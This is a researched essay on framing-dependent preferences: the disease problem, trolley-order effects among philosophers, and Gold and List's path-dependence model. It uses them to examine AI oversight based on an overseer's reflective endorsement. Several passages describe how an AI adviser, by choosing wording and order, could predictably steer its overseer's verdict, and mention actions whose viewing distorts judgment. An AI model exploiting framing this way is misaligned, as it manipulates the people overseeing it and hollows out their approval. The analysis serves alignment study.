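# Framing-dependent preferences and whether arguments can be presented neutrally

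## What is a framing-dependent preference, and why does it matter for an AI's overseer?

A preference is framing-dependent when it changes with the wording, order or display of the options, even though the options and their consequences stay the same. Psychologists call this change a framing effect. The best-known example is a problem about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it.

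One group of 152 participants chose between Program A, under which "200 people will be saved", and Program B, which offered a "1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved" and a 2/3 probability that nobody would be. In this group, 72% chose A, the certain option. A separate group of 155 read the same story with the same outcomes worded as deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die", while Program D carried a "1/3 probability that nobody will die" and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose D, the gamble.

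A and C are the same programme, because if exactly 200 of the 600 people at risk live, 400 die. B and D are also the same, because "all 600 saved" means "nobody dies", "nobody saved" means "600 die", and the probabilities are the same. A and C match only if "200 people will be saved" means that exactly 200 live and the rest die, which is how *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) spells it out.

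Tversky and Kahneman attribute the switch to a change in reference point. Readers who see the word "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while readers who see "die" tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. People tend to avoid risk when they compare gains and accept it when they compare losses. Most readers therefore prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600, but prefer a two-in-three chance of losing 600 to losing 400 for certain.

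### Writing the frame into the choice

Standard economic theory describes a chooser by a function c that picks one option from any set of options A. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) adds the frame f as a second input, so c(A, f) is the option someone picks from A under f. In the disease problem, A contains the two programmes, and f is either the "saved" wording or the "die" wording. For a person who would choose with the majority in both groups, c(A, saved) is the certain programme and c(A, die) is the gamble. This person violates description invariance, which requires that c(A, f) = c(A, g) whenever f and g describe the same options.

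The word "frame" has two senses. Tversky and Kahneman used it for the chooser's conception of the acts and outcomes, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the chooser's own norms and habits. Salant and Rubinstein use it for an observable feature of the situation that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway. (Bernheim and Rangel, working independently on welfare, call such features ancillary conditions.) The second sense is the useful one for anyone preparing a presentation, because a writer controls the wording but not how the reader interprets it.

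Whether a preference is framing-dependent depends on what counts as "irrelevant". Salant and Rubinstein warn that extra information is often relevant, in which case it is not a frame. A matchmaker who picks one man for one woman and a different man for another is not showing a framing effect, because the two matches are different outcomes. Somebody has to judge which differences count. In their 1986 report *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman leave that judgement to the chooser: invariance covers any two versions "that the decision maker, upon reflection, would view as alternative descriptions" of one problem. So the definition of a framing effect already appeals to reflection, but only about whether two descriptions are of the same problem. A person can be sure that two texts describe the same programme and still be torn about whether to adopt it.

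### Wording, order, default and method of asking

The disease problem varies the wording, as does a simpler example that Gold and List mention, which involves no risk. People judge the quality of beef differently when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Sellers know about such effects. When shops proposed to charge more for payment by credit card, card industry representatives asked them to call the price difference a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. Tversky and Kahneman point out that customers give up a discount more readily than they accept a surcharge.

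The order of options can affect a choice even when the wording stays the same. Salant and Rubinstein mention voters swayed by the order of names on a ballot, and they give a simple mechanism that would produce such an effect. A chooser goes down a list and stops at the first option whose value passes some threshold. If two options pass, the chooser takes whichever is listed first, so reversing the list changes the choice.

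A default is the option the chooser gets unless they change it, such as one the seller has already ticked. In the model Salant and Rubinstein use, each option x has a value u(x), and the default gets a bonus β(x). The chooser keeps the default if u(x) + β(x) is at least as high as the value of every alternative. If the bonus is positive, the chooser can pick an option when it is the default but reject it when another option is.

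The way people are asked for their preference is a less obvious kind of frame. Gold and List describe experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic with pairs of gambles. One gamble gave an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1. The other gave a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents. Both are worth $1.40 on average. When asked which gamble they would rather play, people tended to choose the one with the likelier win, yet they set a higher selling price on the one with the larger prize. In a follow-up at a casino, 81% of those who chose the gamble with the likelier win priced the other one higher.

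The same thing happens without gambling. In another experiment, people compared two candidates for an engineering job, each scored on technical knowledge and on human relations. When they saw all four scores and chose between the candidates, 65% took the one with more technical knowledge. The experimenters also left one score blank and asked what number would make the candidates equally good. From the answers, they inferred that only 34% rated the technical candidate higher. Strictly, these cases violate what psychologists call procedure invariance, not description invariance, because the descriptions of the options never changed. Gold and List count both kinds of violation as framing effects, and both raise the same difficulty for an overseer.

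### The frame inside an overseer's endorsement

Some proposals for safe AI rest on a person's approval. In *Abstract approval-direction*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent that picks the action a with the highest V(a), where V(a) is how good its human operator would consider a to be "upon reflection". The operator is the overseer, the person or group whose approval the AI should follow. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down the overseer's values, or settle which theory of rational choice is correct, before building the system. If the agent considered dismantling its user's brain to learn what was in it, it would drop the plan, because the user would plainly not approve. Christiano adds that "the operator" and "upon reflection" both still need a definition.

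*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the same standard a more modest role. It says that people may acceptably rely on the model in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it.

Reflective endorsement is the approval an overseer would give after considering the relevant facts and arguments under stated conditions. Suppose an AI advises a health minister during the epidemic in the disease problem, and the minister would react as the majority did in each group. The AI is meant to recommend whatever the minister would endorse. The minister would approve the certain programme if the outcomes were described as lives saved, but the gamble if they were described as deaths. Both descriptions are accurate. Even if the AI could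 predict the minister's reaction to each one perfectly, it could not determine which programme to recommend, because the quantity it is trying to predict has the form c(A, f) and nobody has specified which f to use.

The other kinds of frame arise here too. The AI has to present its proposals in some order, and one of them may be the default if the minister does nothing. The minister must also answer in some form. V(a) is a score for a single action, so assigning it is more like pricing a gamble than choosing between two. The gambling experiments show that people can put a higher price on one gamble and still choose the other.

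Giving the overseer time to reflect adds to what the framing, f, must specify. An overseer who thinks for a week still considers the arguments in a particular order and in particular words, even if the words are their own, and both are part of f. If the overseer would reach the same verdict under every f, we could talk about what the overseer would endorse without mentioning f. Otherwise we have to specify it, just as we have to specify the time of day when giving the depth of a tidal harbour.

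Tversky and Kahneman's two groups had the same facts but chose differently, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the difference. This is a problem for Christiano's argument that to judge an action well enough to guide an AI, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows and nothing more. Christiano also raises the possibility that a system searching for highly rated actions will come upon ones where "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". The health minister's judgment can be swayed without any such action, because an adviser with two true sentences available must begin with one of them.

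### Having a form and favouring a verdict

Every presentation has some form, since it has to use particular words and start somewhere, but it doesn't follow that every presentation favours some verdict. For example, every map has a scale, but the scale makes no difference to which of two towns lies further north. Similarly, a vegetarian will turn down the beef whether the label reads "75% lean" or "25% fat". In the notation, c always takes an f, but we have to find out whether changing f changes the result for a given person and question. Tversky and Kahneman describe their effects as large and systematic "although by no means universal", and later experimenters have measured how much the size varies.

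Saying that a wording "favours" an option also requires a point of comparison. The 1981 experiment compared two wordings. It had no third group that learned about the programmes without any wording, and it could not have had one. The results show that the two wordings led to different choices, but they don't show which wording, if either, led people away from what they really prefer.

The figures of 72% and 22% for the certain programme come from different groups of people, so the experiment did not observe anyone reversing a choice. But if the two groups were alike, then, sampling error aside, at most 22% of people would take the certain programme under both wordings, because only 22% take it under the "die" wording. Since 72% take it under the "saved" wording, at least 50% would take it there and switch to the gamble under the "die" wording. The figures do not show which people would switch.

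Framing can change how many people choose an option without changing which option wins a vote. Tversky and Kahneman report a study by McNeil and colleagues in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 survived the treatment, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the numbers were 100, 77 and 22. Some participants saw these survival figures and others saw the corresponding deaths (10, 32 and 66 for surgery; 0, 23 and 78 for radiation). Support for radiation was 18% with the survival figures and 44% with the deaths. By the same reasoning as before, at least a quarter of people would choose a different treatment depending on the wording. But most people chose surgery under both framings, so a committee deciding by vote would have chosen it either way.

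To see individuals reverse their preferences, an experimenter has to ask the same people twice. Tversky and Kahneman gave 205 respondents two problems about money. The first was a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would receive either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and had to choose between them before the game began. The second problem was a direct choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Since 80% of 25% is 20%, both problems offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Yet 104 respondents, about half, gave conflicting answers. Of these, 83 switched in the direction the researchers predicted, choosing the $30 in the two-stage game and the chance of $45 in the direct choice, and 21 switched the other way. The 21 suggest that some of the switching was just wavering, but wavering alone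 would not produce such an uneven split.

The disease problem is similar. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that the conflict persists even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Respondents were typically puzzled when shown their two answers. After rereading the problem, they still wanted the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. This finding is the important one for an AI with a single overseer, because whether a wording would change that person's yes to a no matters more than how many people it would sway.

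### Four senses of "neutral"

The natural remedy is to ask for a neutral presentation, one that does not itself favour a verdict. People who ask for this may mean quite different things.

They may want a presentation that is balanced between the sides. For example, a leaflet for a town's vote on a dam might give supporters and opponents one page each, with the order drawn by lot. The leaflet is balanced because it treats both sides equally, even if both leave out the same awkward fact. Balance is also different from reticence. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude, by default, to keep its own opinion on abortion to itself while remaining free to discuss the arguments, but a speaker who does this can still favor one side in the discussion.

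A presentation may instead be neutral in the sense that it includes everything relevant to the decision. Both versions of the lung cancer problem meet this standard for the survival statistics, because anyone who reads that 68 of 100 patients are alive after a year can work out that 32 have died.

"Neutral" can also mean invariant, so that no accurate rewording would change the verdict. In symbols, c(A, f) = c(A, g) for every accurate frame g. Suppose a patient chooses surgery after reading the survival figures, then reads the same figures stated as deaths, and still chooses surgery. The choice is invariant across those two wordings. Kahneman and Tversky recommend testing a preference like this, by deliberately framing the problem in more than one way. Invariance depends on the reader as well as the text, so the same page of figures could be neutral for one patient and not for the next.

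Finally, a presentation may be authoritative, meaning that there is a reason to follow it even though other presentations would lead to a different choice, and that this reason does not depend on which choice it favours. Business schools have traditionally taught students to consider a financial decision in terms of total assets and not of separate gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky show that this can change what people choose. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the opposite pair. Added together, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which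 is better whether one wins or loses. When another 86 people saw the sums already added up, all of them chose the better pair. The reason for adding first is that it shows what a person will end up with, and one can accept that reason before knowing which pair it will favour. By contrast, Tversky and Kahneman write that in the disease problem it is "not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

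## Do framing effects survive expertise and reflection?

In the original disease problem, support for the certain programme differed by 50 percentage points between the two wordings, an unusually large effect. Later experimenters have found the same effect many times, but usually about half as large. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of more than 40 experiments modelled on the disease problem. On average, 63% of people chose the certain option when the wording mentioned gains and 41% when it mentioned losses, a gap of 22 points.

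Psychologists often express the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Kühberger translates a d of 0.60 into a shift from 36% to 64% of people choosing an option. A 1998 meta-analysis of framing experiments with about 30,000 participants found an average effect of 0.31. Such averages can be too high because journals prefer to publish significant results, which is known as publication bias. Steiger and Kühberger extended the analysis in 2018 and corrected for this bias, but they got a higher figure, 0.52. The Many Labs project avoided the bias by combining the results of every replication it included, and found an effect of 0.60. Im and Chen calculated an effect of 0.61, on a closely related scale, from a Covid-19 survey in which more than 100,000 people in 49 countries answered a version of the disease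 problem. The effect in the 1981 experiment was about 1.05 on that scale.

The details of the story make little difference to the framing effect. In *Accelerating psychological science with metastudies*, DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues varied the subject (human lives, animals, crops or money), the stakes, the probabilities and the layout of the options. The gap averaged about 26 points, according to Kühberger, and held up across almost all variations. Some other kinds of framing have much weaker effects. Telling people what they will gain by acting, instead of what they will lose by not acting, changes a message's persuasiveness by only about d = 0.10. Labels like "75% lean" lose some or all of their influence once people have tried the product.

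The evidence on moral judgements is less settled. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pools 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, in which researchers framed moral questions in positive or negative terms. The average effect was 0.50 when different people saw each wording. This literature did show publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the estimate. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments* cites an effect of 0.22 from a recent meta-analysis of the same subject, and this is probably the corrected estimate. An effect of 0.22 is a shift of about 11 percentage points by Kühberger's conversion.

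### Philosophers and the trolley problem

*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, found that philosophers were no less prone to framing effects than other people with graduate degrees. If the effects came from carelessness or inexperience, moral philosophers should be less prone to them. The study compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant answered two problems like the disease problem, one worded as lives saved and the other as deaths. On whichever problem came first, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording, a gap of 47 points. Among the others, the figures were 83% and 43%, a gap of 40 points. Chance could explain the difference between the two gaps.

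The same people also judged trolley problems, thought experiments in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one. In Switch, the agent diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, the agent shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Drop is like Push except that the agent pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor. Each participant saw Switch and one of the other two cases, in random order, and rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

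Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Push's average changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The order therefore affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two acts. When Switch came first, 24% gave both the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman observe that people who judge Switch second tend to match it to the case they have just rated. Somebody who has just condemned pushing the hiker may feel they have to condemn diverting the boxcar too. If so, the order mattered partly because people wanted to be consistent.

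The experimenters asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case", and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the others. Reflection did affect their verdicts, since 39% of them rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the others, but the framing and order effects were no smaller.

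The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the problems, claimed expertise on them, or reported having had a stable opinion before the experiment. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases equally was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. For the remaining philosophers it was 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 ethicists, and the difference in the size of the order effect between the groups falls just short of statistical significance, so we shouldn't conclude that ethicists are more easily swayed.

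An overseer who reflects will probably look for general principles, and these may also depend on which cases come up first. In earlier experiments, published in 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Either 62% or 46% endorsed it, depending on the order of the cases they had just judged. The later experiment did not reproduce this result (the figures were 59% and 62%). But on another abstract question, 32% of philosophers who had seen Drop thought it morally better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable difference. The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that philosophical skill could make matters worse, because a person who is good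 at generalising can turn a reaction to one example into a principle and apply it to other cases.

Experts outside philosophy also respond to frames. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on the disease problem than college students did. Later work has confirmed the findings about philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

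The evidence on thinking harder is less consistent. Kühberger cites experiments in which forcing people to deliberate reduced the framing effect, and others that looked for a larger effect under time pressure. But people who habitually think things through are not reliably less susceptible, and being good with numbers helps little. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) pooled experiments on dilemmas like Push, with 14,003 participants, in which researchers interfered with careful thought, for example by setting a time limit, or encouraged a particular style of thinking. On average, this did not significantly change people's verdicts. Rehren's analysis was not about framing, but it gives little reason to expect that a slightly longer pause would change people's views.

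### Showing people their own inconsistency

An overseer could also compare their own conflicting answers. In an early experiment of this kind, Slovic and Tversky (1974) had people read arguments for and against the independence axiom, a standard rule of rational choice. According to the axiom, mixing the same extra possibility into two options should not change which one a person prefers.

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in which people break this rule. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so someone who follows the rule and takes the certain million must also take the 11% chance.

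Slovic and Tversky found that people kept violating Savage's axiom after reading the arguments for it (recounted in *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026). Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, repeated the test with 147 people whose choices affected their payment, and got the same result. These violations are not strictly framing effects, because the two pairs contain different gambles, and a person might have a considered reason for treating them differently. Such a reason is harder to find when only the description has changed.

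In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They then showed the students where their answers had changed with the framing and let them reconsider. They also split the axioms of expected utility theory into steps small enough to seem self-evident. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms. The exception involved regret, or comparison with what might have happened instead.

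The most detailed figures on how people resolve such conflicts come from *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022). The experimenters began by asking 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted each of six axioms to make choices for them. For example, somebody who prefers lottery A to B and B to C could let transitivity choose A over C. About 85% accepted a typical axiom. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, the experimenters also offered a reversed version of each axiom, such as one that would choose C over A. Only about 10% accepted these.

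The participants then chose between lotteries, knowing that one of their decisions would determine their payment. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the experimenters showed each participant the axiom they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. Participants could change the choices, give up the axiom, do both or do nothing.

There were 468 such conflicts. In 47% of them, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule and kept their choices. In 37% they changed neither, so they still endorsed a rule their choices violated. In the remaining 3% they did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the rule. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a variant where it cost $1 to turn down a rule, people accepted more rules and had more conflicts to sort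 out. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's consistency axiom, the closest of their axioms to description invariance, says that a person who chooses A over B once should always choose A over B. People changed their lottery choices in 79% of the 52 conflicts with this axiom and left 13% unresolved. For the independence axiom, they changed their choices in 34% of conflicts and left 47% unresolved. People therefore seem more ready to correct inconsistent answers to the same question than violations of a more complicated rule.

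But people may change an answer just to go along with whatever rule is on the screen, without having recognised a mistake. The reversed rules help check for this. When people resolved a conflict with a real axiom, they changed their choices to fit it in 79% of cases, compared with 36% for a reversed rule. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the independence axiom and its reverse, and people changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with each.

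Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found a robust tendency to side with the axiom more than with its reverse for only two of the six, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second, a person who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. They found no such tendency for the consistency rule, but so few people had accepted its reverse that the comparison could hardly have detected one.

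Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had accepted and broken this axiom corrected 21% of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. The difference is significant, but the figure for the axiom in the original laboratory data was 71%. The online participants left most of their violations uncorrected, even though this was one of the two axioms that people found most convincing.

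Confronting people with their violations also means presenting their choices in a particular way. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both main methods for finding out whether people regard violations as mistakes involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck used neutral language and offered no default, but their screen still showed a rule next to the choices and explained which choices would have followed from it. Someone who saw only their own two answers might react differently.

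An overseer who wants to be consistent still has to choose between the two verdicts. A person who chose A over B in one problem and B over A in another can satisfy the axiom by changing either answer. The health minister in the epidemic could likewise approve the certain programme under both wordings, or the gamble under both. The trolley experiments suggest that people may make their later answer match their first, in which case the order of the questions would determine the verdict.

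### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses the research on framing to argue against the view that we can be justified in holding some moral beliefs, called intuitions, without inferring them from other beliefs. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) sets out his argument. Intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects. There are many such circumstances, and we ought to know this. Therefore, a person who forms an intuition in such circumstances is justified in holding it only if they can support it by inference from other beliefs. Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't set an exact threshold for reliability, but he gives a 45% chance of error as an example of one that is too high.

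Demaree-Cotton accepts that unreliable intuitions need support but argues that the experiments don't show enough unreliability. She estimates the share of people whose verdicts depend on the frame by taking the difference between the percentages who give a particular verdict under each frame. For instance, Haidt and Baron told people two versions of a story about a man who lies to a buyer about a defective car. When the version with a stranger came first, 88% judged the lie worse if the buyer was a friend, compared with 66% when the version with a friend came first. From this 22-point difference, she estimates that 78% of people would have given the same verdict in either order. Across the significant effects she collected, that share averages about 80%.

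She also expects framing to affect everyday moral beliefs less than it affects judgments in the experiments, which mostly use strange dilemmas on which people have no firm view. Research outside ethics has found weaker framing effects, or none, when people hold strong attitudes or are personally involved. On her reading, some dilemmas show no order effects, including the footbridge case on which Push is based. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman, with a much larger sample, found a small order effect for Push (d = 0.18).

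Her method can underestimate how many people switch. As in the disease problem, the difference between two groups is only the minimum share of people who could be switching, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. In Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game, her method would give a figure of 30%, when about half switched. Even if some of them were only wavering, wavering also makes a judgement unreliable.

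A verdict that depends on the frame can still be right, which also supports her argument. If the question has two possible answers and each frame is equally common, someone who always follows the frame will be right half the time. So if 20% of verdicts depend on the frame, framing accounts for an error rate of about 10%. Her case against dismissing moral intuitions wholesale therefore seems sound, even if fewer than 80% of verdicts are stable.

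The average is less reassuring for an overseer because it excludes the disease problem and others like it. Demaree-Cotton leaves these out because they ask people to choose an option, not to judge whether an act is right. But an overseer approves or rejects actions, which is closer to choosing a programme than to rating how bad a lie was. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also regard the disease problem as calling for a moral judgement, since other people's lives are at stake. If it counts, the 47-point gap among philosophers means, by Demaree-Cotton's method, that only 53% of them would have given the same answer under both wordings.

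Another difference between an overseer and an ordinary person is that the overseer has an adviser who chooses the frame. Demaree-Cotton points out that people who give the answer their frame favours are more likely than average to have given it because of the frame. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. If nobody switched in the opposite direction, about 60% of those who chose the gamble under the "die" wording would have chosen the certain option under the "saved" wording. She still uses the average likelihood, because people outside the laboratory rarely know which frame they are exposed to. That reason doesn't apply to an AI that writes the presentation, since it chooses the frame and, if it can predict the overseer's reactions, can also predict which answer each wording favours.

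### Reflecting for longer than a minute

The designers of such an AI cannot count on choosing an expert overseer, or on telling the overseer to think carefully, to cancel the influence of wording. Showing the overseer their conflicting answers is more promising, since it leads some people to revise them, but many would keep both answers.

However, all of this reflection was short. The philosophers in the reflection group typically spent about a minute or a minute and a half on each problem. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory sessions, people made dozens of decisions in about an hour. Online, the participants who changed their choices to fit the independence axiom took an average of only 28 seconds to make their first click. An overseer deciding whether to approve an important action might have weeks, and could consult other people, look up facts and return to the question after the first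 impression had faded, but none of these experiments tested that kind of reflection.

The philosophers' careers offer indirect evidence about longer reflection. Of those in the 2015 experiment, 77% were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, and 40% said they already had a stable opinion about them. Some had presumably thought about these questions for years, though not about one decision with real consequences, and people can be mistaken about how stable their opinions are. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their results surprising. They still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote one of the classic papers on the trolley problem, would have changed her verdicts with the order of the cases. But they have no evidence yet of a level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

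A direct test would present the same decision in different words to two similar groups, give both several weeks to reflect and access to the same information, and then compare their verdicts. Asking participants whether their views were settled would not be enough, because each group could settle firmly on the verdict its original wording favoured.

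## How can the same considerations lead one person to opposite verdicts?

Someone who reaches opposite verdicts after reading two wordings of the same question may have reasoned validly both times. Gold and List show how, using a model of a person who considers claims one at a time and sticks to whatever they have already accepted. In this model, the conflict comes from the views the person brings to the question, and the wording only affects which of those views come up first.

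### Two paths through the disease problem

The target proposition is the claim the person has to decide on. For the health minister in the epidemic, it is that the certain programme is better than the gamble. Background propositions are the other claims the person might consider while deciding, including facts about the options and principles about what matters. The person's initial disposition on each claim is the judgement they would make if they considered it on its own. In symbols, δ(φ) = 1 if they would accept the claim φ, and δ(φ) = 0 if they would not.

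The decision path, Ω, is the order in which the person considers the claims. If the claims they have already accepted entail the new one, they accept it, and if those claims entail its negation, they accept the negation. Their initial disposition matters only when the accepted claims entail neither. Gold and List call this the modus ponens rule, after the inference from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q".

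Suppose the minister is disposed to accept four facts about the programmes and two principles:

- The certain programme is sure to save some people.
- The gamble might save no one.
- Under the certain programme, some people are sure to die.
- The gamble might avoid all deaths.
- Do not risk saving no one: a programme that is sure to save some people is better than one that might save no one.
- Do not consign people to certain death: a programme that might avoid all deaths is better than one under which some people are sure to die.

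The minister finds each of these plausible on its own, but has no immediate opinion about which programme is better.

Gold and List suggest that the "saved" wording makes people think first about saving lives. The minister accepts that the certain programme is sure to save some people, that the gamble might save no one, and that one should not risk saving no one. These claims entail the target proposition, that the certain programme is better, so the minister accepts it and stops deliberating. After the "die" wording, the minister accepts that some people are sure to die under the certain programme, that the gamble might avoid all deaths, and that one should not consign people to certain death. These claims entail that the gamble is better. The two arguments share no premises, and neither contains a factual error or an invalid step.

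As stated, the principles are very strong. "Do not risk saving no one" implies that saving one person for certain is better than a 99% chance of saving all 600, and few people would agree with that. But an initial disposition is only a reaction to a claim in isolation, so the minister may not think of such cases when forming one.

### Why the order matters

The minister is implicitly inconsistent about the target proposition, because they are disposed to accept two sets of claims that entail opposite verdicts on it. Each set is consistent in itself. The minister is not explicitly inconsistent, because they are not disposed to both accept and deny any single claim.

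List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, proved that this is exactly the condition under which the order can reverse a verdict. For a person who follows the modus ponens rule, some path leads to a claim and another leads to its negation if and only if the person's initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about that claim. In symbols, let M(δ, Ω) be the set of claims the person has accepted by the end of path Ω, and let ¬φ be the negation of φ. Then

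φ is in M(δ, Ω₁) and ¬φ is in M(δ, Ω₂), for some paths Ω₁ and Ω₂,

if and only if

Ψ₁ entails φ and Ψ₂ entails ¬φ, for some consistent sets Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ of claims that the person is disposed to accept.

An implicit inconsistency is enough to lead the person to opposite verdicts on φ, depending on which claims they consider first. If they start with Ψ₁, they accept each claim in it, because the claims are consistent with each other and the person is disposed to accept them all. They must then accept φ, because Ψ₁ entails it. If they start with Ψ₂, they must accept ¬φ for the same reason.

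Conversely, if one path leads a person to accept φ and another leads them to accept ¬φ, the person is implicitly inconsistent. When they accept φ, either they were disposed to accept it anyway or the claims they had already accepted entail it. Those claims either match their initial dispositions or follow from others that do. So some consistent set of claims that they are disposed to accept entails φ, and by the same reasoning another such set entails ¬φ.

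The minister reached a verdict after considering only half of the six claims. A fuller briefing would not necessarily help, because the order of the claims can decide the verdict even when a person considers all of them. List gives an example in which the person is disposed to accept all five claims in the table, which concern compulsory national service.

| Claim | Verdict if freedom comes first | Verdict if crime comes first |
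|---|---|---|
| Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school. | Accept | Reject |
| If they should be free to decide, compulsory service is not justifiable. | Accept | Accept |
| Compulsory service reduces youth crime. | Accept | Accept |
| If it reduces youth crime, compulsory service is justifiable. | Reject | Accept |
| Compulsory service is justifiable. | Reject | Accept |

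If the person starts with the two claims about freedom, they have to conclude that compulsory service is not justifiable. They can still accept that it reduces crime, but not that reducing crime would justify it. If they start with the two claims about crime, they conclude that service is justifiable and have to deny that young people should be free to decide whether to serve. Their views are consistent either way, but the order in which they consider the claims determines which one they give up.

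The minister would have the same experience if they kept reading after choosing the certain programme. They would accept the remaining facts but have to reject "do not consign people to certain death" as a general principle, because they already prefer a programme that violates it. So even a briefing that is neutral in the sense of including everything relevant can lead to different verdicts depending on which page comes first.

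### Do real presentations change the path?

The theorem shows only that a path to each verdict exists. For a framing effect, Gold and List add the empirical condition that two real presentations lead the person along paths to different verdicts. Perhaps nobody would ever follow some of the possible paths, and perhaps no presentation could prompt others. A minister who always considered the deaths first, however the briefing was worded, could be implicitly inconsistent without showing a framing effect.

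Gold and List's evidence comes from the gambles discussed earlier, where people chose the likelier win but put a higher price on the larger prize. They suggest that people think of the principle that a likelier win is better when asked to choose, and of the principle that a larger prize is better when asked for a price. In an experiment they cite, Schkade and Johnson recorded how long people looked at each piece of information. People whose choices and prices conflicted spent more of their time looking at payoffs when setting prices than when choosing. This fits the model, although looking at payoffs for longer does not necessarily mean considering the principle about prizes earlier.

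Experiments in which people write down their thoughts before choosing give more direct evidence. In the disease problem, people who read the "saved" wording tend to list arguments for the certain programme earlier than people who read the "die" wording. Making both groups list their arguments in the opposite order reduces the framing effect but does not remove it. Either people cannot fully suppress the order that the wording prompts, or the wording also influences them in some other way.

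*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) suggests instead that people do not recognise that the two descriptions are equivalent. A reader of the lung cancer statistics, for instance, might not connect the survival figures with the matching death figures. If this were the whole explanation, pointing out the equivalence should remove the effect. But Kahneman and Tversky's respondents typically still felt drawn to both answers after rereading the disease problem, as we would expect if they held conflicting principles.

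### Changing how people resolve conflicts

The modus ponens rule makes early opinions very hard to change. List thinks it suits a court that has to follow precedent, or a government that would lose credibility by reversing a decision. A person thinking in private is freer to change their mind. They might instead follow what Gold and List call the modus tollens rule, under which a person accepts a new claim that conflicts with earlier ones and gives up something they had accepted before.

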